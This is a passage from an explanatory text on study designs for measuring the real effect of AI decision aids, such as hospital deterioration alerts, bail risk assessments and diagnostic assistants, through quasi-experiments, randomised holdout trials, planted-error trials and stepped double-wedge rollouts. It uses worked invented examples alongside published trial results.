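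Even with plenty of data, the method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed when the alert arrived. On the first ward, the response nurse, the 15-minute target and the hospice all arrived in the same January as the alert, so an interrupted time series would show their combined effect as a single jump. The hospital could have made the effects easier to separate by hiring the nurse in January and switching on the alert in July. The data could then have shown a separate jump for each change, although the second would have measured only what the alert added to a ward that already had the nurse.

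### Borrowing a comparison ward

A *difference-in-differences* analysis uses places without the AI to estimate what would have happened anyway. It takes the change at the site with the AI and subtracts the change at a comparison site:

effect = (after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI)

The key assumption is that, without the AI, outcomes at the two sites would have changed by the same amount. They don't need to start at the same level.

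On the first ward, deaths fell from 60 to 48. What the method measures depends on which ward the evaluator compares it with:

| Comparison ward | Its deaths, before and after | Estimated lives saved | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical ward whose patients don't use the hospice | 30, 30 | 12 | The whole package and the hospice |
| Medical ward that keeps the old practice | 60, 56 | 8 | The whole package |
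| Medical ward with the new process but no alert | 60, 50 | 2 | The model, given the new process |

Only the last comparison isolates the model's effect, and it requires a second ward that hired a nurse, trained its staff and set the same target but did not buy the software. Evaluators seldom have such a ward. They are more likely to have data for the other two comparisons, which may look equally suitable in a spreadsheet.

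The same arithmetic applies to CHARTwatch, the alert at St. Michael's. Non-palliative deaths fell by 0.5 percentage points on the ward that used it and by 0.2 points on the other wards, a difference of 0.3 points before any adjustment for differences between patients. This comparison removes the effect of the pandemic only if the pandemic affected all the wards equally, which is doubtful because it didn't bring the same kinds of patients to every ward.

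The estimate can also depend on whether changes are measured in absolute numbers or percentages. Suppose deaths in a comparison ward fall from 30 to 27. Without the AI, deaths in an AI ward that started with 60 might have been expected to fall by the same number, 3, or by the same percentage, 10%, which is 6 deaths. Data from earlier years may show which assumption has held in the past, but a change that affects only one of the wards will bias the estimate under either. Regression to the mean can also bias it if the hospital gave the alert to a ward that had just had an unusually bad year.

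### Introducing the system site by site

In a *staged rollout*, sites start using the system at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The usual model adds three terms: each site's usual outcome level, a change in each period that all sites share, and the effect of the system where it is switched on. For example, a flu epidemic affects every ward in the same month, but each ward starts using the alert system in a different month, so the analyst can separate the two effects.

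The method assumes that outcomes in wards that start early and wards that start late would have followed the same trend without the AI. Randomizing the order makes this more plausible, since a manager might choose to start with the most enthusiastic ward. But the method can't separate the model's effect from the effect of anything that is always introduced with it. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* is a protocol for a staged rollout in six units of a 605-bed American hospital. It treats the model, the means of delivering its output and the joint workflow of doctors and nurses as a single system, so the rollout can measure only their combined effect.

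The protocol also mentions that nurses spend most of their day in one unit, while doctors move between many. A doctor who learns to respond faster in a unit with the alert may do the same in a unit still waiting for it. Patients in the waiting unit would then benefit too, so the estimated effect would be too small.

Comparisons between wards can also mislead if the benefit grows with time. Suppose the alert saves 2 lives on a ward in its first year of use and 6 in its second. Ward A starts using it in year 1 and ward B in year 2. From year 1 to year 2, deaths fall by 4 on ward A and by 2 on ward B. An analyst who uses ward A as the comparison for ward B will conclude that the alert caused 2 deaths on ward B, although it saved lives on both wards. Comparing each new ward only with wards that haven't started yet avoids this error, but by the end of most rollouts none are left.

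### Just above and just below the threshold

An alert's threshold lets researchers compare patients in the same ward at the same time. A patient who scores 64 out of 100 is probably about as ill as one who scores 65, but if the threshold is 65, only the second triggers an alert. A *regression discontinuity* analysis fits one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. The assumption is that nothing else that affects the outcome changes abruptly at that score.

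Comparing patients above and below the threshold removes the effects of many changes that bias the other designs. A pandemic, a new hospice or a better-trained nurse affects both groups, so its effect cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of the alert and of whatever staff do in response.

Gallo and colleagues tested the assumption at Stanford, where a score of 65 triggered an alert calling the nurse and physician to a huddle. Patients just above and just below the threshold were similar in age and in their other illnesses. The researchers found no sign of scores bunching on one side, as they might have if staff had altered the inputs to trigger or avoid an alert. The hospital had also run the score silently on patients admitted before the launch or to units without the alert, and their outcomes showed no clear gap at 65 (an increase of 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence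 interval from −3.7 to 9.1). The 10.4-point reduction after the launch is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the score.

The estimate is less secure than these checks may suggest. It relies on 963 of the 9,938 admitted patients, those within 7 points of the threshold. When Gallo and colleagues widened the window beyond 9 points, the confidence interval included zero. The outcome also combined cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care with calls to the emergency team. A nurse who already has a physician at the bedside may have less reason to call that team, so some of the reduction could be a change in how staff summon help. The estimated reduction in deaths alone was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 6.4 to an increase of 5.6.

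The result also applies only to patients who score close to 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest that staff may already recognise patients with much higher scores as deteriorating, and that those with much lower scores may have little to gain. A hospital can't use the gap at 65 to decide whether to lower its threshold to 50. The design also fails if a second rule uses the same threshold. If the hospital assigned its most experienced nurses to everyone who scored 65 or more, no analysis of the gap could separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the nurses.

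Many hospitals also change the threshold, or the model itself, over time. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to deal with this. The ordinary version assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's results. But when a hospital updates its model using earlier patients' outcomes, those patients' treatment affects later patients' scores. The adapted method calculates what each patient would have scored under every version of the model and threshold used so far, and compares patients with similar sets of scores. Someone with a 12% risk might get treatment early in the study, when the threshold is 10%, but not later, when it is 15%, which gives the analyst more to compare.

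Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tested the method on simulated programmes to prevent heart disease. In one, the clinic could refer only 30% of patients, so it adjusted the referral threshold after every 100 patients, and the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. Referral increased the chance of attending by 24.7 percentage points, and the method estimated 24.0. The method was less accurate when the hospital recalibrated the model itself, estimating an effect of 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0. The team recommends a period without updates at the start and infrequent updates after that, because a model that is updated too often may fit random noise.

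The hospital has to keep every old version of the model or be able to reconstruct it. The method also assumes that the mix of patients and their response to treatment stay the same throughout the study, an assumption the ordinary threshold comparison avoids. If the hospital hires a response nurse between the period when patients at 12% get treatment and the period when they don't, the nurse's effect can get mixed up with the treatment's.

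### Separating advice from prediction in Kentucky

A threshold comparison can also separate the effects of different parts of the package, if an organisation changes one part and leaves the model alone. Kentucky's courts did this in 2011, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses the change to study whether judges respond to an algorithm's prediction or to the advice that comes with it.

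After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge, who decides on bail within a few minutes. The score predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. It came from a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions and ranged from 0 to 24. The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

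In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The method for calculating the score did not change from March 2011 to June 2013. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Following it would require a large change, because 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, while judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail.

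Albright first used a difference-in-differences analysis of about 131,000 cases, comparing the change among low-risk and moderate-risk cases with the change among high-risk ones. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. Among other changes, the law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because this change would have altered the mix of defendants.

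After the law, defendants who scored just below the threshold of 14 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The recommendation changed at the threshold, but so did the label, from "moderate" to "high", and more of the defendants above the threshold had earlier felony convictions. Both of these other differences existed before the law, when the gap in release rates was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

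That may still be too high. Before the law, judges could ignore the risk label, and afterwards they had to consider it. Some of the 6.2 points might come from judges who were hearing the label for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label had the same effect on every judge who heard it, judges were already using it in about 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or 80%, of cases. The recommendation's own effect is then

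6.2 − 0.2 × (effect of the label at the upper threshold)

The label's effect there could be anywhere from 0 to 8.1 points, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. From a base of 16%, this is a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions, with no change in the predictions.

These bounds ignore the uncertainty in the estimates that go into them. The old gap of 6.5 points is particularly uncertain because less than three months of data came from before the law. A separate check by Albright gives some reassurance. It looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about whom a judge would learn almost nothing new from a "low risk" label. Their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

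For judges who already knew the risk label, the recommendation added no information about the defendant. Albright argues that it changed their incentives. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant is arrested again, but nobody finds out when a judge sets money bail that a defendant can't pay and that defendant would have behaved well. After the law took effect, a judge whose lenient decision went wrong could point to the recommendation. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

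The findings are consistent with this explanation, but they don't prove it. Judges may have felt they ought to follow the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Evidence from elections makes the incentive explanation more plausible. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

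An evaluator who compared Kentucky's courts without any algorithm to its courts after 2011 could have credited the prediction with an effect that came from the advice. A hospital could make the same mistake if its alert showed a risk score and also recommended intensive care, because the recommendation might give a cautious doctor some protection from blame for using a scarce bed.

A large change in decisions may have little effect on the outcome that matters. The American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia as a whole and found that they had little to no impact on incarceration rates. It also found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright measured only the first bail decision in each case. Both findings could be correct if many of the defendants whom judges released without money bail would otherwise have paid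 bail and gone home.

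## Randomising what the staff are shown

Albright had to use a change in the law to infer what Kentucky's judges would have decided without a recommendation. A court or hospital can measure this more directly by running its AI system on every case and randomly choosing whether to show the output to the person in charge. The cases for which it withholds the output are called the *holdout group*. The system still records its output for these cases, as in silent running.

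Suppose the first invented ward does this in the alert's second year. For each new patient, a computer randomly chooses whether the model's pages are sent to staff or only logged. Both groups have the same response nurse, trained staff and 15-minute target, and the hospice affects both equally. Apart from chance differences between patients, the groups differ only in whether staff receive the pages. The difference in deaths therefore estimates the model's conditional effect, which on this ward is 2 deaths per 2,000 patients.

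The log also solves the problem in the cardiac arrest study, where staff chose which flagged patients to reassess. The ward can compare patients whose alerts reached the staff with patients whose alerts were only logged, and nobody chose which patients were in each group.

### The Dane County bail trial

Researchers ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, calls it the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released. The algorithm, called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses the defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new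 violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, report that only one judge took part and saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. The algorithm produced a recommendation in every case, so its advice can be compared with the judge's decision whether or not the judge saw it.

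| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when it was hidden, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). An evaluator who had only the first figure might conclude that the judge was following the algorithm most of the time. Showing the PSA hardly changed the share of people who had to post cash bail, which was about 25% in both arms, but it did change which people had to post it.

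### Errors that the records don't show

More agreement with the algorithm improves decisions only if the algorithm is right when the judge would have been wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Court records show the first kind of error but not the second, because nobody knows how a defendant with cash bail would have behaved without it. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes the evaluator can see.

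The trial gets around the problem with some simple algebra. Let D be 1 if the judge requires cash bail and 0 if the judge gives a signature bond. Let Y(0) be 1 if the defendant would misbehave on a signature bond and 0 if not. Then

error rate = P(D = 0, Y(0) = 1) + P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0)

The last term is the one that the records don't show. But everyone who would behave well on a signature bond either got one or didn't, so

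P(D = 1, Y(0) = 0) = P(Y(0) = 0) − P(D = 0, Y(0) = 0)

For people who did get a signature bond, Y(0) is simply the recorded outcome, Y. Substituting gives

error rate = P(Y(0) = 0) + P(D = 0, Y = 1) − P(D = 0, Y = 0)

The court can count the last two terms but not the first, which is the share of all defendants who would behave well on a signature bond. That share doesn't depend on what the judge decides, and because the cases are assigned at random, it is the same in both arms on average. It therefore cancels out when we subtract one error rate from the other.

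An invented court shows the cancellation at work:

| Per 1,000 defendants | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then misconduct | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

The difference in errors is (130 − 620) − (150 − 600) = −40, so showing the score prevents 40 errors per 1,000 defendants. Suppose 700 in every 1,000 would have behaved well on a signature bond. The judge then wrongly required bail from 100 of them with the score hidden and from 80 with it shown, for totals of 250 and 210 errors. If 800 would have behaved well, the totals are 350 and 310. The totals depend on how many defendants would have behaved well, which we don't know, but the difference is 40 in either case.

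In Dane County, the corresponding difference was close to zero for all three kinds of misconduct. The judge agreed with the algorithm more often but was no more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the PSA. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with high scores, which would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases.

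This definition of an error is narrow because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even someone who pays the bail and commits the crime anyway. Counting the crimes that bail prevents would require knowing how each defendant would behave under both decisions, which takes stronger assumptions to estimate.

The algebra also depends on the blinding assumption that showing the judge the PSA affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. Defendants must not know whether the judge has seen a recommendation. If the judge told a man in court that the algorithm had rated him dangerous, he might behave differently on the same bond. Judges in Dane County can also order drug testing or monitoring, which the analysis leaves out. If seeing the PSA led a judge to order more testing, that could also change the defendant's behaviour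 and violate the assumption.

A hospital counting deaths can compare the two groups directly, without the algebra or this assumption, because whatever the staff decided, it finds out whether the patient died.

### Would the algorithm do better alone?

The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided, so its error rate can only be bounded. The uncertainty comes from cases where the algorithm recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, which were 9.4% of cases when the PSA was hidden. The algorithm was right in all of these cases if every defendant would have behaved well, and the judge was right in all of them if none would have. The gap between their error rates is therefore known only to within a range of about 19 percentage points (2 × 9.4). When the judge saw the PSA, only 7.4% of cases were of this kind. Because the defendants in the two arms are comparable, this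 narrows the range to 15 points or less.

Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would impose unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also clearly higher. Whether a court should prefer the judge depends on how bad it considers an unnecessary cash bail relative to a wrongly granted signature bond. The data favour the judge if the court considers it at least 0.35 times as bad for violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad for missed court dates. Below those values, the trial doesn't show which is better.

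Researchers can use the same data to assess an algorithm that wasn't in the trial if they can compute its recommendation for every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama3, a 2024 language model, by giving it the PSA's inputs and asking for a decision. It too was harsher than the judge and made more errors. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since the model is old and was given only a dozen facts about each defendant. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) suggests that the limited facts may matter as much as the model's limitations. In that study, a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the information already in the court data, but none of that information predicted reoffending well either.

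Other algorithms have done better against judges. *Man and machine* describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to deal with selective labels. In their simulations, following a machine-learning algorithm's advice could have cut misconduct (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The Dane County result is therefore evidence about the PSA, not about algorithms in general.

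*Man and machine* concludes from the trial that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice, but one judge made all 1,891 decisions, so they can't show how other judges would respond. In Kentucky, where judges had to give a reason for rejecting the recommendation, release without money bail rose by 15 points. The different rules around the algorithm may explain the contrast, though the courts differ in other ways too.

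### What the two arms have in common

Randomising the display can't measure the effect of anything present in both arms. On the invented ward, the nurse, the course and the target save 6 lives a year whether or not the pages go out, so the difference between the arms would not include those lives.

The AI can also change the care of patients whose alerts are hidden. Suppose nurses make fewer rounds because they expect the computer to alert them. Without the AI, the ward would have 50 deaths per 2,000 patients. With the AI and fewer rounds, it has 53 when the alerts are hidden and 49 when they are shown. The trial's estimate would be 4 lives saved, but installing the AI saved only 1. A similar error arises if alerts about some patients draw the response nurse away from others whose alerts are hidden.

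What a judge learns in one case can carry over to the next. Raji and Liu point out that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in only half the cases might ignore it altogether. They model three ways in which a trial's design could affect how readily the judge follows the algorithm:

- *Exposure*: the judge follows it more after seeing it in a larger share of cases. Suppose a judge takes scores seriously only if they come with more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows half of them will find no effect, although the same judge would follow the algorithm if it were always on.
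- *Capacity*: the judge follows it less after seeing many high-risk warnings. Here the trial errs in the opposite direction. If a ward's staff can answer ten pages a day and the model generates sixteen, hiding half leaves eight, and staff answer them all. After the trial, at least six a day will go unanswered.
- *Trust*: the judge follows it less after seeing it make mistakes.

Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly to make carry-over less likely. An earlier analysis of the trial had tested for carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that the earlier analysts thought their test might be too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour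 changes as they keep using a tool.

An evaluator can avoid carry-over between cases by randomising people or wards, so that each judge or nurse always sees the output or never does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation based on how effects spread. Randomising people or wards makes the sample much smaller, since a court with six judges then has six units to compare instead of 1,891.

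### Adding more arms

To measure the process as well as the model, a trial needs more conditions. The four conditions on the first invented ward could be four arms of a trial. Each question then has its own subtraction:

| Question | Subtraction | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| What does the whole package achieve? | Old practice − new process with model | 56 − 48 = 8 |
| What does the new process achieve without an alert? | Old practice − new process without alert | 56 − 50 = 6 |
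| What does the model add to the new process? | New process without alert − new process with model | 50 − 48 = 2 |
| What does a simple rule add to it? | New process without alert − new process with simple rule | 50 − 49 = 1 |
| What does the model add beyond a simple rule? | New process with simple rule − new process with model | 49 − 48 = 1 |

The hospital can't measure the interaction between the model and the process with these four arms. It would need a fifth, in which staff get the model's alerts but otherwise keep to the old practice.

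The arms also need different kinds of randomisation. A nurse who walks the ward can't be on duty for one patient and absent for the next, so the hospital has to randomise whole wards to the old practice or the new process. Within the new-process wards, it can randomise the alerts by patient if it accepts some carry-over.

The greater obstacle is the number of patients needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the whole package's effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each of the two arms, and more if it randomised wards. Detecting the 2 lives saved by the model would take about 375,000 patients per arm, which the ward would need 375 years to reach at 2,000 admissions a year. Comparing only patients who triggered an alert, or would have, reduces the number, but it would still be too large for one hospital.

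Many trials therefore measure something more common than death, such as whether the diagnosis was right. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that randomisation can't show that such a measure represents the benefit people care about. For example, a trial might show that AI-written summaries save doctors time without showing that the summaries preserve the notes' clinical meaning.

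Researchers can also hold the model fixed and vary the process around it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 US-licensed clinicians, compared consulting an AI system before forming a diagnosis with consulting it afterwards for a second opinion. Six participants, all in the second-opinion arm, didn't always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case description without their own answer. The researchers kept them in their assigned arm. This preserves the benefit of randomising, but the result is then the effect of telling clinicians to follow a procedure, which may be smaller than the effect of following it.

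### Planting errors in the output

A trial that randomises whether staff see a model's output measures the average effect of its good and bad advice together. To find out how much of the model's error ends up in the staff's decisions, researchers can randomise whether the advice is right.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to the summary by NEJM Clinician.

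The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the 14.4-point fall in correct first choices came entirely from the other three, where the fall must have been about 29 points. If the 30% of physicians who didn't consult the recommendations were also unaffected, the fall among those who did was about 41 points. Both figures are rough, because physicians who noticed an error may have trusted later, correct recommendations less, and some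 of the fall would then have come from cases without errors.

The trial can't show whether these physicians would do better without the AI, because all of them had access to it. If they would have got 80% of first choices right on their own, correct advice raises their accuracy by 10.5 points and wrong advice lowers it by about 18, so the AI helps on balance unless it is wrong in more than about 36% of cases. If they would have got 88% right, the AI does harm overall once it is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. To use the result in deciding whether to buy the AI, a hospital would need to know its own doctors' unaided accuracy and how often the model is wrong on its own patients.

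The trial can't measure the effect of the training either, since all 44 physicians had it. In the newsletter article *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, Jan Beger concludes that AI literacy doesn't by itself protect clinicians from a confident wrong answer. That is right, but untrained physicians might have done much worse. Beger dates the trial's publication in NEJM AI to May 2026 and describes the model as a current frontier model, but GPT-4o no longer was one.

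Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A model's real mistakes are probably more common in difficult cases, where the doctor is also less likely to know the answer. Researchers could use the model's recorded mistakes instead of invented ones, but they could hardly show either kind to doctors treating real patients.

Correct advice from an AI system doesn't always improve staff decisions. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a language model working alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources, but access to the model did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Because the cases were written with known answers, the researchers could measure the model's accuracy directly instead of estimating bounds on it.

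### Genin and Grote's critique

Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, accept that trials need randomisation but argue that it isn't enough, because bias can also enter after patients are randomly assigned. They examined the seven completed trials of AI-assisted care then known. Most had many patients but very few clinicians (four to eight in the five trials for which the paper gives a number). It was often unclear whether the same clinician treated patients in both arms.

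With so few clinicians, the result can depend on who they are. Genin and Grote cite an experiment in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with an AI system's help. Less experienced doctors benefited a good deal, while experienced ones benefited only slightly and did worse in the rare cases where they gave up a confident diagnosis to agree with the AI. If three of six doctors are senior and a trial randomly assigns three of the six to use the AI, there is a one-in-ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group.

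Genin and Grote therefore prefer to assign patients to doctors first and then randomise each pairing, so that every doctor works both with and without the AI. But this allows carry-over from one case to the next, which may bias the estimate. Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising the doctors themselves if they have dozens of them. If they have only six, they have to choose between the risk of carry-over and an estimate that depends heavily on which doctors got the AI.

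They also worry that doctors without the AI will work harder because they know they are being compared with it, which they call the John Henry effect. One team tried to prevent such effects in a trial of AI-assisted colonoscopy by giving the comparison group a sham AI that drew alert boxes around bubbles, faeces and other things that looked like polyps but weren't. In both groups, a senior colleague pointed out the alerts with a laser, so the doctor performing the examination didn't know which system was in use.

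Genin and Grote call the sham "algorithmic sabotage". Unlike a sugar pill, which has no active ingredient, the sham can distract a doctor with false alerts. Suppose doctors find polyps in 30% of patients when they work unassisted, 27% with the sham and 34% with the real system. The blinded trial would show a gain of 7 percentage points, but the gain over normal practice is only 4.

*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a radiology trial protocol, takes the opposite view. It uses a sham AI as a placebo and recommends this design for other trials in the field. It argues that doctors who know they are working with an AI may try to outdo it or rely on it too much, which makes the AI's true effect hard to determine.

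The disagreement is partly about what the trial should measure. A sham helps to separate the effect of the information in the model's output from the effect of knowing that an AI is present. But doctors in an ordinary clinic will know that an AI is present, and if that makes them careless, their carelessness is part of the system's effect in practice. Normal practice is therefore the better comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. Genin and Grote suggest adding a third, unassisted group to a different blinded design, in which a hidden human generates the comparison group's alerts. Adding such a group to a sham trial would show how much harm the sham does.

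*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* raises a more practical objection, that conventional trials take too long and test a fixed system, while clinical AI keeps changing. Logs like those kept in Dane County can help, because researchers can run a new model on the old cases and put bounds on how well it would have done alone. But the old cases can't show how the judge would have responded to the new model's advice, because the judge never saw it.

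## How the effect changes as staff get used to the AI

A patient deterioration alert can run on the same software for three years and have a different effect each year, because staff behave differently as they get used to it. A nurse may stop checking its output after it gets fifty patients right, or stop answering its pages after twenty false alarms. Doctors may lose a skill they no longer practise. In a hospital or a military targeting team, a manager who notices that staff nearly always agree with the model may cut the time for checking each case from ten minutes to two. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to rely on it too little later.

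### Four effects

Suppose doctors use an AI system to help diagnose patients. Their errors per 100 cases depend on whether they have the AI for the current case and whether they had it for earlier ones.

| | No AI now | AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI before | 20 | 14 |
| Long use of the AI before | 24 | 17 |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each the difference between two of these cells. The outcome here is errors, so a negative number is an improvement.

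- The *global effect* compares doctors who have always had the AI with doctors who have never had it: 17 − 20 = −3.
- The *immediate effect* compares doctors using it for the first time with doctors who have never had it: 14 − 20 = −6.
- The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users: 17 − 14 = +3.
- The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have just lost the AI after long use with doctors who never had it: 24 − 20 = +4. A loss of this kind is often called deskilling.

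The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (−6 + 3 = −3). A trial that ended after each doctor's first few cases would show twice the benefit the hospital will get in the long run.

Switching the AI off to see what happens can also mislead. If the hospital switched it off after a year, errors would rise from 17 to 24 per 100 cases, and the AI would seem to prevent 7. But doctors who had never used it would have made only 20, so installing it prevented 3.

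All four cells describe the same month, which separates habituation from other changes over time. Suppose that in the study's first month, doctors made 22 errors without the AI and 15 with it, an effect of −7. A year later, the effect is −3 for doctors who are used to the AI and −6 for first-time users. Habituation therefore accounts for 3 of the 4 errors by which the benefit has shrunk. The other 1 is the drop from 7 to 6 among first-time users, perhaps because the unaided doctors have become more experienced.

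The hospital can't tell from the habituation effect what went wrong. The doctors may have come to trust the AI too much or begun to ignore it. A log of the model's output would help, because doctors who trust the AI too much make extra errors where the model was wrong, while doctors who ignore it make them where the model was right. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviewing the staff. If the AI does harm at first and helps later, they suggest letting staff practise with it on realistic training cases before using it on real ones.

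### Why randomising case by case gives the wrong answer

In Dane County, the same judge saw the algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. If the hospital ran its trial this way, each doctor would have the AI for half of the cases and would get partly used to it. If half the exposure produces half of each change, the doctors would make 15.5 errors with the AI (halfway from 14 to 17) and 22 without it (halfway from 20 to 24). The trial would find an effect of −6.5, more than twice the true global effect of −3, because the doctors would be only partly used to the AI and would already have lost some of their skill at working without it.

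The bias can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi work through three simple models of how people adapt, leaving out any loss of skill. In the first, which is like Raji and Liu's exposure effect, people follow the algorithm more after using it more. Suppose each case has two options, and unaided doctors choose the one the algorithm would recommend 60% of the time. Seeing the recommendation raises this to 70% at first, and to 90% after long use on every case. The algorithm is right 80% of the time, and doctors follow its good and bad advice equally readily. For every 10 extra cases in which they follow it, they correct 8 errors and introduce 2, a net gain of 6. Full use raises agreement by 30 percentage points, so accuracy rises by 18 points. In a trial that shows the recommendation in half the cases, doctors build up only half of the extra trust, so agreement reaches 80% when they see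 the recommendation, and the measured gain is 12 points.

In the second model, of alert fatigue, each wrong recommendation lowers trust, as in Raji and Liu's trust effect. The trial overstates the benefit because its staff see only half as many wrong recommendations as they would in normal use. In a long trial of an algorithm that is better than a coin toss, this bias is largest when the algorithm is right 75% of the time, because a more accurate algorithm lowers trust less and staff lose less by ignoring a less accurate one. In the third model, staff gradually learn when to trust the algorithm, and the trial understates the benefit because they get only half as much practice as they would in normal use.

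### Staggered starts and staggered withdrawals

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial. It randomly assigns each member of staff to a schedule. An ordinary stepped wedge is a staged rollout in random order, so it has only staggered starts. The double wedge adds staggered withdrawals, a group that always has the AI and a group that never does. A three-month version has six schedules:

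| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | AI | AI | AI |
| Always off | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Starts in month 2 | No AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in month 3 | No AI | No AI | AI |
| Stops in month 2 | AI | No AI | No AI |
| Stops in month 3 | AI | AI | No AI |

In month 3, the 17 in the example comes from the group that has always had the AI, and the 20 comes from the group that has never had it. The 14 comes from the group that has just started using the AI, and the 24 comes from the group that has just stopped. Results from the group that stopped in month 2 could also show whether staff regain lost skill.

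The double wedge needs a lot of staff because it divides them among so many schedules. With five periods, Wang and Baiocchi's recommended allocation leaves only about 27% of the staff for estimating the global effect in the last period. In their simulations, when trust grew as strongly as in the example above, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with about 175 or more decision-makers. When trust grew a quarter as much, it needed about 3,700. A hospital with 40 doctors that wants only the global effect would do better to give half of them the AI throughout and the other half no AI. But neither that design nor case-by-case randomisation gives a straightforward estimate of the other three effects.

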